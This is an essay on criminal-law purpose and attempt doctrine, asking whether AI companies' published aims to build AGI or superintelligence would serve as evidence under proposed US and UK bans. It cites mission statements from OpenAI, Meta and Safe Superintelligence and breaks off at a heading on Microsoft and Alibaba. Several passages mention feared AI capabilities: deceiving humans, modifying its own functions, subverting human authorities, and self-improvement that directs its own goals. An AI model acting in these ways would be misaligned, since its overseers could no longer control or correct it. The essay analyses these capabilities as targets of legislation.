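# Company mission statements about AGI and superintelligence as evidence of a prohibited purpose

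## What a ban on superintelligence would have to prove

Several AI companies say publicly that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, though companies and legislators define it differently. The companies state this aim in their mission statements, which include charters, founding announcements and leaders' letters explaining what the company exists to do.

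In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop superintelligence. Neither bill is law, and no court has tried anyone for such an offence. If one passed, a prosecutor might read a jury the sentence "we are building superintelligence" from a company's website. For now, only existing criminal law and the wording of the bills can indicate how much that would prove. The answer depends first on the state of mind that the offence requires.

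### Purpose, knowledge and attempt

Most serious crimes require both an act and a state of mind. American lawyers take much of their vocabulary for states of mind from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many states copied in part. Under the Code, a person acts with purpose if their "conscious object" is to bring about a result. They act with knowledge if they are aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. Recklessness is a lower standard and means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

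Two neighbours might each mow the lawn at six on a Sunday morning, making the same noise and foreseeing that it will wake the family next door. One wants to finish before the heat, while the other has quarrelled with the family and mows in order to wake them. Only the second neighbour has waking the family as a purpose.

Purpose also includes the means a person chooses. A burglar who breaks a window to reach the jewellery breaks it on purpose, even if he doesn't care about the glass. So a company that says it is building superintelligence to cure diseases still states a purpose of building superintelligence, because that is its chosen means to a benevolent goal. If a company instead builds better coding assistants, and its executives expect that somebody's coding assistants will one day become superintelligent, it has knowledge at most. It probably has less than that, since it would be hard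 to show that anyone was practically certain where a given project would end.

A developer buys chips, collects data, hires researchers and starts a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data) whether it wants a somewhat better assistant or a machine that outperforms everyone alive. For months or years, the developer's aim may be the only thing that separates a forbidden project from a lawful one. The aim matters less once a superintelligent system exists, because examiners can then test what the system does. But waiting until then would defeat the purpose of a ban for its supporters, who fear that nobody could control the finished system.

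The law of attempt covers unfinished crimes. The Model Penal Code requires the defendant to act with the criminal purpose and take "a substantial step in a course of conduct planned to culminate in" the crime. A step counts as substantial only if it is "strongly corroborative of the actor's criminal purpose". The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place of the intended crime, and possessing materials that are specially designed for the crime or that can serve no lawful purpose in the circumstances.

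For an AI company this test splits the evidence in two. The mission statement is direct evidence of the aim, but publishing a sentence is hardly a step towards building a machine. The data centre is a step, and an enormous one, but it corroborates the aim only weakly, because a company with entirely lawful plans would want the same data centre. Nothing in it resembles a burglar's tools. Conduct that is difficult to explain without the aim would do much better, such as a research plan whose milestones make sense only on the way to superintelligence, or a team whose sole assignment is to get there. (A separate rule of evidence demands outside support for some out-of-court admissions. That rule concerns how a prosecutor proves a crime, while the condition in the Code is part of what an attempt is.)

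Under some versions of attempt law, the company's words would play no role at this stage. In the New Zealand case *R v Barker* (1924), Justice John Salmond held that the act must by itself be sufficient evidence of the criminal intent. Under that test, building an ordinary data centre could not be an attempt, whatever the company had announced. The Code uses a looser test, under which the act must corroborate the purpose but other evidence, including the defendant's own words, can help to establish it. A frank mission statement would therefore be much more useful to a prosecutor under the Code if the building's purpose were ambiguous.

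The Code also judges defendants on the circumstances as they believe them to be, so a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket has attempted theft. By the same reasoning, a company could count as attempting to build superintelligence even if its method could never work, and a court would not have to settle the scientific dispute over whether the method could succeed. The company's belief about its own project would therefore matter more, and mission statements are one place where companies publish such beliefs.

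The Code is a model, and the applicable law would depend on the jurisdiction. The American bill would create a federal offence. Congress has never passed a general attempt statute, but where a particular federal law punishes attempts, the appeals courts have widely adopted the substantial-step test. In England and Wales, the Criminal Attempts Act 1981 requires intent and an act that is "more than merely preparatory". English judges also distinguish purpose from knowledge less sharply. Since *R v Woollin* (1998), a jury may find that a defendant intended a result if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew it was.

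A prosecutor would also have to prove whose purpose a mission statement reflects, since the statement belongs to the company and only a person can go to prison. Federal courts attribute to a company the acts and intentions of employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, so the company may be easier to prosecute than an individual. An engineer who joined for the salary and worked on speech recognition does not share the founders' purpose just because their letter is on the company website, but the chief executive who wrote the letter is at much greater legal risk.

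### What the proposals would forbid

Proposals for a ban differ in how much weight they give to purpose. The best-known is the Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Its introduction says that many leading AI companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence within the coming decade. The signatories ask for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The companies' declared aims explain why the signatories think a ban is urgent, but the demand itself covers "development" and doesn't specify a mental state. That is normal for a one-sentence petition but would be a serious gap in a criminal statute. Developers often find out what a model can do only after training it, so a company could plausibly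 develop a forbidden system without intending to.

The first policy listed in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, by the British campaign group ControlAI, is "Banning the deliberate development of superintelligence". In ordinary legal usage "deliberate" refers to purpose, so a company's declared aim would be close to the centre of a case under such a ban. The ban would also be easiest to enforce against companies that state their aims publicly. The plan also lists a prohibition on precursors to superintelligence, such as automated AI research and hacking; a duty on companies to demonstrate before running an AI that it will not use forbidden capabilities; and a licensing system for advanced development. Officials could apply all of these without establishing a developer's purpose.

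ControlAI then turned the campaign into a bill. It reports in *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the text with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. The bill is meant to prohibit superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom, monitor and restrict its precursors, and start British-led negotiations on an international agreement. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Its central definition, quoted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers systems that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through a capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

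This definition is based on dangerous capability rather than intelligence. That affects what a prosecutor would need to show about purpose, because a company that aims to build something very clever does not obviously aim to build something that can displace the authorities. Pinsent Masons report that the offences could carry large fines or imprisonment, but mention no required state of mind. Where an Act does not specify one, English courts presume that Parliament meant to require a guilty mind. The House of Lords set out this presumption in *Sweet v Parsley*, and clear words or necessary implication can displace it. The presumption is strong for a serious offence that carries prison. Even so, the prosecution would not necessarily have to prove purpose, since knowledge of what the system could do might be enough.

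The bill is unlikely to become law. Private members' bills, which individual MPs introduce without the government, rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. On the day the bill was introduced, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers would not support it but had not ruled out narrower measures on national security risks.

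The American bill is broader and harsher. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The Senate version is S. 5493. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of a banned system. One covers a system that equals or outdoes people at many kinds of mental work, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The other covers a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Reports on the bill as introduced describe a slightly higher bar for the first definition. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Neither version mentions anyone's aim, but the difference between them matters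 because a ban on systems that merely match people would also cover AGI.

The bill's penalties make a developer's aim relevant. The early summary provides for punishing anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's prohibitions and pauses, with up to 20 years in prison for persons and what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty for companies. The sponsors compare this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Attempting a crime usually requires intent. The Supreme Court noted in *Braxton v. United States* (1991) that attempted murder requires intent to kill, even though a person can commit murder without it. On that reading, a penalty for attempting to build superintelligence would require proof that the defendant was trying to build it, and a company's mission statement would be obvious evidence.

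According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), however, the criminal penalties in the introduced bill cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Prosecutors would therefore not have to show that a company wanted superintelligence, as they would under a purpose standard. It would be enough to show that the company was aware of a substantial risk of breaking the prohibition and went ahead without justification. A published promise to build superintelligence would make it hard for a company to claim that it had never considered the possibility. Even a company that disclaimed any such aim could provide evidence of its awareness by discussing the risk.

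The bill also has a second prohibition, which covers systems that are not superintelligent. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. It forbids any person to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that others include the capacity to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

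Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, argues that these clauses already cover existing products. It cites the sponsors' September press release, in which they say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. It also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI used in research and development. The magazine concedes that it is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" carries no such qualifier. If this reading is right, prosecutors could bring a case over a present-day system without addressing superintelligence. The company's technical reports would then matter more than its mission, because they show what it knew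 about its models.

A third part of the bill does not depend on a company's aims. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and rules in place. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Counting operations is much easier than proving purpose, and a company above the threshold would gain nothing from a modest mission statement.

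Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, though several current employees of AI companies have endorsed it. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Casar has proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term once and doesn't define it. A narrow bill like Casar's would make a different kind of company statement relevant, those about automating research.

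In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned against superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and certain dangerous research. The treaty would bind states, so a company's state of mind would matter only under the national laws implementing it. If those laws mainly limited computing power, a prosecutor would have little need to use the company's mission statement as evidence.

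### Executives' words in the legislation

Legislators have begun to use AI executives' statements, though mostly for purposes other than proving purpose. The longest collection is in the findings of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which quote or describe industry leaders at length. Sanders introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI.

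Most of the quotations are forecasts or warnings. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI predicts that most white-collar work "will be fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". Elon Musk compares AI to "summoning the demon". Dario Amodei of Anthropic writes that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". None of them says in these quotations what his company is trying to make. A company could forecast the automation of white-collar work whether it was building superintelligence itself, watching competitors build it, or building something less capable.

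Sam Altman of OpenAI comes closest. The findings quote his 2023 call for "some degree of coordination among the leading development efforts", so that "the development of superintelligence" would happen safely. Altman evidently expected superintelligence to be developed, and a jury could reasonably infer that he counted OpenAI among the leading efforts. But Altman was arguing for regulation, and the sentence alone is better evidence that he foresaw superintelligence than that he had decided to build it.

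Mark Zuckerberg's entry records that he is building a data centre in Louisiana the size of Manhattan, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. In a prosecution for attempt, that would be evidence of a step toward the crime. But the entry contains no quotation, so the prosecutor would need other evidence of his purpose.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it, and Amodei has said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms. A defence lawyer might offer these statements as signs that the companies did not want to build superintelligence. That argument would be weak if the companies carried on anyway, because people often deliberately pursue things they would prefer nobody pursued.

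The warnings are more useful to a prosecutor if the offence requires only recklessness, since a person who has publicly described a danger cannot easily deny being aware of it. But knowing that AI may destroy jobs, or even kill people, is not the same as knowing that a particular model is likely to have a banned capability. The findings are part of a bill that has not passed, and even if they were enacted, a prosecutor would still have to prove the defendant's state of mind with evidence at trial.

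Sanders's office used company statements differently when it announced the superintelligence ban. Its release of 3 September 2026, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, promises a law that "holds these frontier labs to their words", a reference to their safety pledges. Meta said it would "stop development" and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders and Casar accuse the companies of doing nothing meaningful to back up these pledges.

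A pledge to stop at a danger point shows that a company thought it might reach one, but on its face the pledge suggests that the company did not want superintelligence. To prove purpose, a prosecutor would need the companies' statements about what they are trying to build.

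## What OpenAI has said it is trying to build

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has restated its aim many times since 2015, and each side in a trial could find statements to support its case. Some are about building AGI, and others are about ensuring that AGI benefits people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has gone further and named superintelligence as the aim.

### Five parts of a statement

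If a company states on its website, "we are building superintelligence, safely", the statement's value as evidence depends on who made it and when, the verb used, what the company says it is building, and the condition attached.

A statement about what OpenAI is trying to build might come from the company itself, a chief executive's personal blog, or a recruiter's job advertisement. The meaning of "we" also needs checking, because technology executives use it for their company, their industry and sometimes all of humanity.

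A court can learn most about OpenAI's state of mind from the verbs in the company's statements. "Build", "aim" and "try" express a purpose. "Expect" and "believe" introduce forecasts, which are closer to knowledge than to purpose. "Ensure" is harder to classify, because someone can ensure something about a thing that others make. For example, a harbour master ensures that ships dock safely but does not build them.

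The object of a statement is what the speaker wants to make. A ban forbids one kind of thing, so even a frank statement about making something else does little to prove a prohibited purpose.

The word "safely" puts a condition on the aim. Under the Model Penal Code, a conditional purpose still counts as a purpose unless the condition removes the harm that the law is meant to prevent. For example, a burglar who plans to steal only if he finds jewellery still has the purpose of stealing, but a guest who plans to take an umbrella only if it is her own does not. So "safely" would be a good defence under a ban on unsafe superintelligence, but a poor one under a ban on all superintelligence.

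The prosecution has to prove the defendant's purpose at the time of the act, so a statement from 2015 is weak evidence about a training run in 2027 unless the company has kept repeating it.

### The founding announcement and the charter

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of the founders, introduced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company. Its stated goal was to "advance digital intelligence in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity" (OpenAI, 2015), which is vague enough to describe the work of a university department. Further down, the founders discussed human-level AI as a forecast. They thought that AI might in the extreme case match people at "virtually every intellectual task", and they hoped that by then OpenAI would be a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. A prosecutor could use the announcement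 to show that the founders foresaw human-level AI and wanted to be at the front of the field, but it does not state an aim of building AGI.

Altman (2025) later stated that aim in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, where he recalled that the founders had "wanted to figure out how to build [AGI] and make it broadly beneficial". He was a co-chair of OpenAI at the start, so he was well placed to know. His recollection is better evidence of the founders' aim than the announcement is, although he wrote it nine years later, when the project had succeeded beyond most people's expectations.

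OpenAI evidently edited its 2015 announcement at some point without changing the date. The version now on its website says the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which reproduced the announcement on the Future of Life Institute's site the same day, ends the phrase with "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that ending a day later. The word "safely" qualified how widely to share AI rather than whether to build it, so its removal has little bearing on purpose. But a lawyer who quoted the current page as OpenAI's 2015 wording would be misquoting it.

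In 2018 OpenAI published a short charter that set out a much more definite goal. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and said its mission was to "ensure" that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI said it would "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but would also consider the mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome".

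The defence would rely on the word "ensure". It would argue that OpenAI expected somebody to build AGI and set itself the task of making the result good for everyone. Building AGI was one way to do that, and OpenAI said openly that it would be content if others built it instead.

The prosecution would reply that "attempt to directly build" is an unusually plain statement of purpose for a company document. The mission may be the end, but OpenAI named building as the means, and people choose their means on purpose. OpenAI's willingness to settle for helping another developer is a weak defence, because helping to build a forbidden system would probably be a crime in its own right. The defence would do better to point out that the charter concerns AGI, and that the AGI it describes is "safe and beneficial".

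The charter's best-known promise supports both readings. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left too little time for safety precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but it said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

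OpenAI's promise to give up its own project seems to help a prosecutor more than a defence lawyer, at least under a ban that covered AGI. A defence lawyer could say that a company determined to build AGI would never make such a promise, since it would have to stop just as AGI came within reach. A prosecutor would point to the words "before we do", which only make sense if OpenAI was trying to build AGI itself. OpenAI also did not offer to stop AGI from being built, and it would have joined the other project after giving up its own.

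OpenAI's charter would be much weaker evidence of a prohibited purpose if a ban covered only superintelligence. The charter uses the abbreviation "AGI" twelve times but never uses the word "superintelligence".

Readers often replace the charter's verb, "ensure", when they summarise it. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes the stated mission of OpenAI and other leading companies as to "pursue" AGI, and VentureBeat (2025) called "developing" AGI OpenAI's stated goal. Neither paraphrase would be evidence of what OpenAI intended, but a paraphrase by the company itself could be. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable mission, complains that the company sometimes describes the mission as building AGI, and cites an OpenAI job advertisement. The campaign objects because it wants OpenAI to abide by the word "ensure". The advertisement would help a prosecutor,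 though a recruiter's wording carries less weight than the board's.

### The tax returns

As an American charity, OpenAI's non-profit must file a public tax return, Form 990, each year with a short description of its mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) contains the descriptions for 2016 to 2024. They changed as follows.

| Tax year | What OpenAI said it would do | Condition or qualification |
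|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "advance digital intelligence"; "help the world build safe AI technology" | in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole; sharing its plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | the same | the line about sharing plans openly is gone |
| 2020 | the same | "as a whole" is gone |
| 2021 | "build general-purpose artificial intelligence" | that "benefits humanity" |
| 2022–2023 | the same | that "safely benefits humanity" |
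| 2024 | "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | none |

OpenAI's tax return for 2021 was the first in which it described its mission as building general-purpose AI. Its charter had used "ensure" since 2018, so for three tax years its two public mission statements used different verbs.

The mission statements in the returns are also attributable to Altman. He signed OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) on 13 November 2024, when the mission was still "to build", and the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025. Unlike most mission statements, these come under a signed declaration, on penalty of perjury, that the return is true, correct and complete to the best of the signer's knowledge.

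The removal of the word "safely" drew public attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who studies the accountability of non-profits, noticed it in the 2024 return, and Gioino reported it in Fortune in February 2026, in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. She wrote that the word had been in every earlier filing, but her list of wordings shows it only in 2022 and 2023. Returns before 2022 referred to "safe AI technology". Ebrahim believes the rewording signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety.

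He may be right about the company's priorities. But "safely" was only a condition, and dropping it doesn't change what OpenAI wanted to make. The same edit also replaced "build" with "ensure", which matters more for proving purpose, though most of the coverage overlooked it. A defence lawyer could argue that from November 2025 OpenAI no longer told the tax authorities that its mission was to build anything.

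The second page of the same document would weaken that argument. In describing the year's work, OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 refers to "the importance of building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity", which includes both of the missing words. OpenAI's public explanation, which Gioino quotes, would also help the prosecution. The company said it had rephrased the mission and planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI" and sharing the benefits, so by its own account the new verb described the same project.

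### Altman's posts about superintelligence

The documents above from before 2025 were about AGI or something vaguer. On 5 January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI" as it had traditionally understood the term, and that it was "beginning to turn our aim beyond that, to superintelligence in the true sense".

A prosecutor would find this statement far more useful than the charter. "Our aim" is close to a dictionary definition of purpose, and a ban would name superintelligence. Altman also meant something beyond AGI by the word. A month earlier, in remarks that TIME quoted, he had described "a long continuation from what we call AGI to what we call superintelligence".

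The defence has some arguments here. Altman was writing on his own blog, in a reflective post that also covers his dismissal and reinstatement in 2023. The phrase "beginning to turn" suggests a change of direction rather than a settled programme. He did not define superintelligence, and he explained its appeal by writing of "superintelligent tools" that would speed up science.

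## What Meta, Safe Superintelligence and other companies have said

Altman announced OpenAI's turn towards superintelligence on his personal blog. Other companies have put the word in a name. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has a division named Meta Superintelligence Labs, Microsoft has a superintelligence team, and one of OpenAI's founders runs a start-up named Safe Superintelligence. A name proves little about purpose because it doesn't specify what the company is trying to do with superintelligence. To find that out, a court would have to read what the company's leaders wrote to explain the name.

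### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created the division in a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) obtained and printed in full. He forecast that "developing superintelligence is coming into sight" and said he was "fully committed to doing what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He was organising the company's AI work "to build towards our vision: personal superintelligence for everyone". "Build towards" implies that the goal is some way off, but it still expresses a purpose, to which Zuckerberg attached no safety condition.

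Zuckerberg wrote the memo for employees, so it isn't strictly a mission statement. A jury might trust it more for that reason, because a chief executive's instructions to staff are less likely to be advertising than his public statements. But he also used much of the memo to list eleven newly hired researchers and their achievements, and he probably expected that a reporter would obtain it, as one did.

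The new division included far more than a superintelligence project. Zuckerberg combined "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. FAIR (Fundamental AI Research) is Meta's older research group. The existing teams included those behind Llama, then Meta's main family of models, which powered an assistant with more than a billion monthly users. Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data-labelling company Scale AI, became Chief AI Officer and head of the division. Nat Friedman, former head of the software platform GitHub, joined him to lead AI products and applied research.

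A person could work at Meta Superintelligence Labs and spend every day improving a chatbot inside WhatsApp. The word "superintelligence" in their department's name would be very little evidence of what they were trying to make.

Meta's new lab, which Zuckerberg described as a "small talent-dense effort" separate from the continuing work on Llama, is a better place to look for a prohibited purpose. But the only target he set for it was "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". That meant catching up with competitors, which a company with no interest in superintelligence would also have wanted to do. Fortune reported that Llama 4 had fallen short of expectations and that Meta had not yet released a model with "reasoning" capabilities, as its rivals had.

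Meta's attempts to buy other companies are just as ambiguous. According to Fortune, Meta tried to acquire Safe Superintelligence, whose only declared business is building superintelligence, and was turned down. That attempt looks hard to explain unless Meta also aimed to build superintelligence. But Meta also tried to buy Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and was offering enormous sums to individual researchers at the time, so it may simply have wanted the companies' employees.

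Zuckerberg addressed the public a month later in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025. He had described superintelligence as "coming into sight" in June, and he now wrote that it was "now in sight". His reason was that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", and he called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable".

That remark describes what Meta had observed, so it is evidence of knowledge more than of purpose. A prosecutor could use it under the American bill's second prohibition, which covers systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, to show that Meta knew its systems were contributing to their own development. The word "slow" would help the defence argue that the systems could not "greatly accelerate" that research.

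Zuckerberg wrote that "Meta's vision is to bring personal superintelligence to everyone", which could mean distributing a system that others had built. He removed the ambiguity at the end of the letter, where he said that Meta believed in "building personal superintelligence" and had the resources and expertise to build the infrastructure for it.

It is harder to tell what Meta intends to build. Zuckerberg described something that runs on glasses that capture what the wearer sees, and helps its owner reach goals and be a better friend. A very good assistant might fit that description. But he also contrasted Meta with others in the industry who wanted superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work". On that account, Meta and its rivals are making the same technology and disagree about who should control it. "Personal" would then describe how Meta plans to distribute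 superintelligence, and a court would have no reason to read it as meaning a weaker machine.

This time Zuckerberg mentioned safety, writing that Meta would have to work hard to reduce the risks and be "careful about what we choose to open source", meaning which models it would publish for anyone to run and modify. Decisions about open-sourcing come after a model exists, and he named no circumstance in which Meta would decline to build one.

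Zuckerberg returned to the subject in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July that treated the arrival of superintelligence as settled. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) quotes his view that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist, but who will have access to it". Meta published a much longer essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, on 10 August. The op-ed and the essay have similar titles and share several phrases, so a lawyer would need to check which one a quotation comes from.

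Zuckerberg's essay is easier to attribute to Meta than Altman's blog post is to OpenAI. The trade publication PPC Land reports that Meta published the essay in its corporate newsroom in eight languages, with no byline except the closing signature. Zuckerberg wrote "I" for many of his predictions and policy proposals, and "Meta" or "we" for what the company was doing.

He also used a plainer verb than before. He listed ways in which "Meta is building personal superintelligence", and said the company would deliver it "by training leading models and then maximizing availability". The present tense matters because the company was describing both what it was doing and what it aimed to achieve.

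A defence lawyer would read the jury the list that follows, which includes a personal agent that plans baking recipes for Zuckerberg and his daughter, tools for making videos and starting businesses, and a patient tutor. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that on the same day as the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer. It also reports that Meta's models power Instagram and Facebook. All of this is consistent with Meta using "superintelligence" as a name for its next consumer products.

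A later passage is much harder to fit into that account. Zuckerberg argued that once AI systems can improve themselves unaided, any lab that does not give them substantial computing power to do so "will inherently fall behind". He proposed that Meta and like-minded companies build so much computing capacity that they could "allocate enough to recursive self-improvement to remain competitive" while devoting most of it to people's own goals. He conceded that an AI improving itself in this way is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals".

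Planning a baking session doesn't require that. The passage depends on a capability that Meta might never achieve, and Zuckerberg presented it as a response to competition. But he was describing what Meta intended to do if it achieved the capability, and a conditional purpose is usually still a purpose. If Congress passed a narrow law against recursive self-improvement, as Representative Casar has proposed, these few paragraphs would be more useful to a prosecutor than everything Zuckerberg has written about personal superintelligence.

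The essay's safety conditions mostly concern release. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. For self-improving systems, Zuckerberg said only that labs should watch them carefully and "coordinate and adjust appropriately" at any sign of harmful behaviour. His main safeguard was to distribute superintelligence widely so that many superintelligent agents would keep one another in check. A court applying a ban on development could hardly accept this as a condition that removes the harm, because it involves building more of the systems the ban prohibits.

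### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, announced Safe Superintelligence on 19 June 2024 (Hetzner 2024, Fortune). His co-founders were Daniel Levy, also from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. In the founding statement on its website, the company describes itself as the world's first "straight-shot" lab of its kind, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It calls this "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap".

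Of all the statements by AI companies, this is the easiest to read as a statement of purpose. The company itself calls superintelligence its "goal", a word that needs no interpretation. The founders did not define superintelligence, but they said they would make nothing else, which leaves no room to argue that the word covers chatbots and recipe planners.

Safe Superintelligence's statements that it has only one goal also affect how a court would view its conduct. Meta can point to the lawful products that run on its computers, but Safe Superintelligence said that its team, investors and business model were "all aligned" to achieve its single goal, so by its own account every chip it bought was for superintelligence. Similarly, a Meta engineer could truthfully say that he joined to work on video tools, but a researcher who answered Safe Superintelligence's advertisement for people "dedicated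 to focusing on SSI and nothing else" would find it difficult to claim another purpose.

The best evidence for the defence is the word "safe". GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?* quotes Sutskever as saying he meant safe "like nuclear safety", as opposed to the "trust and safety" work of internet companies. This suggests he meant preventing catastrophes, whereas safety teams at internet companies mostly police content. The founders also planned to make their systems more capable as fast as possible, provided that "our safety always remains ahead". Taken literally, this condition would require the company to slow development if safety fell behind, and Zuckerberg made no comparable promise.

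If a law banned uncontrollable systems, the company could argue that it had never aimed to build one. But the American bill's first definition depends on how a system performs compared with people, so a safe superintelligence would be just as illegal as a dangerous one.

Sutskever has since loosened the plan. In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the company still meant to go straight for superintelligence, and he replied, "Maybe." He saw merit in staying out of the market, where companies face difficult trade-offs, but gave two reasons he might change his mind. Superintelligence might take a long time, and there was value in having the most powerful AI "out there impacting the world", because people struggle to imagine such systems until they see them.

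He also told Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might affect the company's plans. He said that even a straight shot would involve a gradual release, and that the only question was what to release first.

The defence would quote Sutskever's "Maybe", since a company that might sell ordinary AI before reaching superintelligence has an innocent use for its computers. But he was answering a question about how the company would get there. He kept the goal and still used the word, describing success as producing "some kind of safe superintelligence".

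Sutskever did change what he meant by "superintelligence". He compared the first version to a "superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little and is eager to learn a job. Patel suggested that he meant a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. This creates a timing problem for a prosecutor. If a law defines superintelligence by what a system can do, a system might not meet the definition when its training ends but meet it months later, while working in a customer's office, even though the company had aimed for that later result.

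Sutskever was also less enthusiastic than Zuckerberg about self-improving AI. He said everyone had fixed on it as the one big idea, and that it would be better to build AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thought capping the power of the strongest systems would help, though he wasn't sure how to do it. If a law prohibited only recursive self-improvement, his interview would be fairly good evidence for the defence.

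Safe Superintelligence repeated its original aim in July 2026, in a joint release announcing an investment by the chip maker Nvidia. The release again describes the company as having "one goal and one product" (NVIDIA, 2026). Because it came eight months after Sutskever's "Maybe", a prosecutor could use it to answer the objection that the founding statement was out of date. But the phrase appears in the standard description at the foot of the release, which companies tend to copy from one announcement to the next. The main text refers to "a powerful and robustly aligned artificial intelligence", which is a vaguer aim.

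The deal would increase the company's computing power about tenfold. Nvidia said it had invested after "obtaining rare access" to the company's closely guarded research, so its staff may be among the few outsiders who could testify about whether the work matches the mission. They might also need their own lawyers, because the American bill would forbid funding certain precursor systems as well as developing them, and Nvidia put its name to a document that states the purpose of its investment.

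SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) notes that Safe Superintelligence (SSI) had raised more than $7 billion without releasing a notable model or research paper. A month later, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that investors were pressing Sutskever for signs of a product, and that one expected a first model within days. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that none had appeared by 25 November. Without products to examine, a court would rely more on SSI's statements than on Meta's, at least until it obtained SSI's research records.

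### Microsoft and Alibaba

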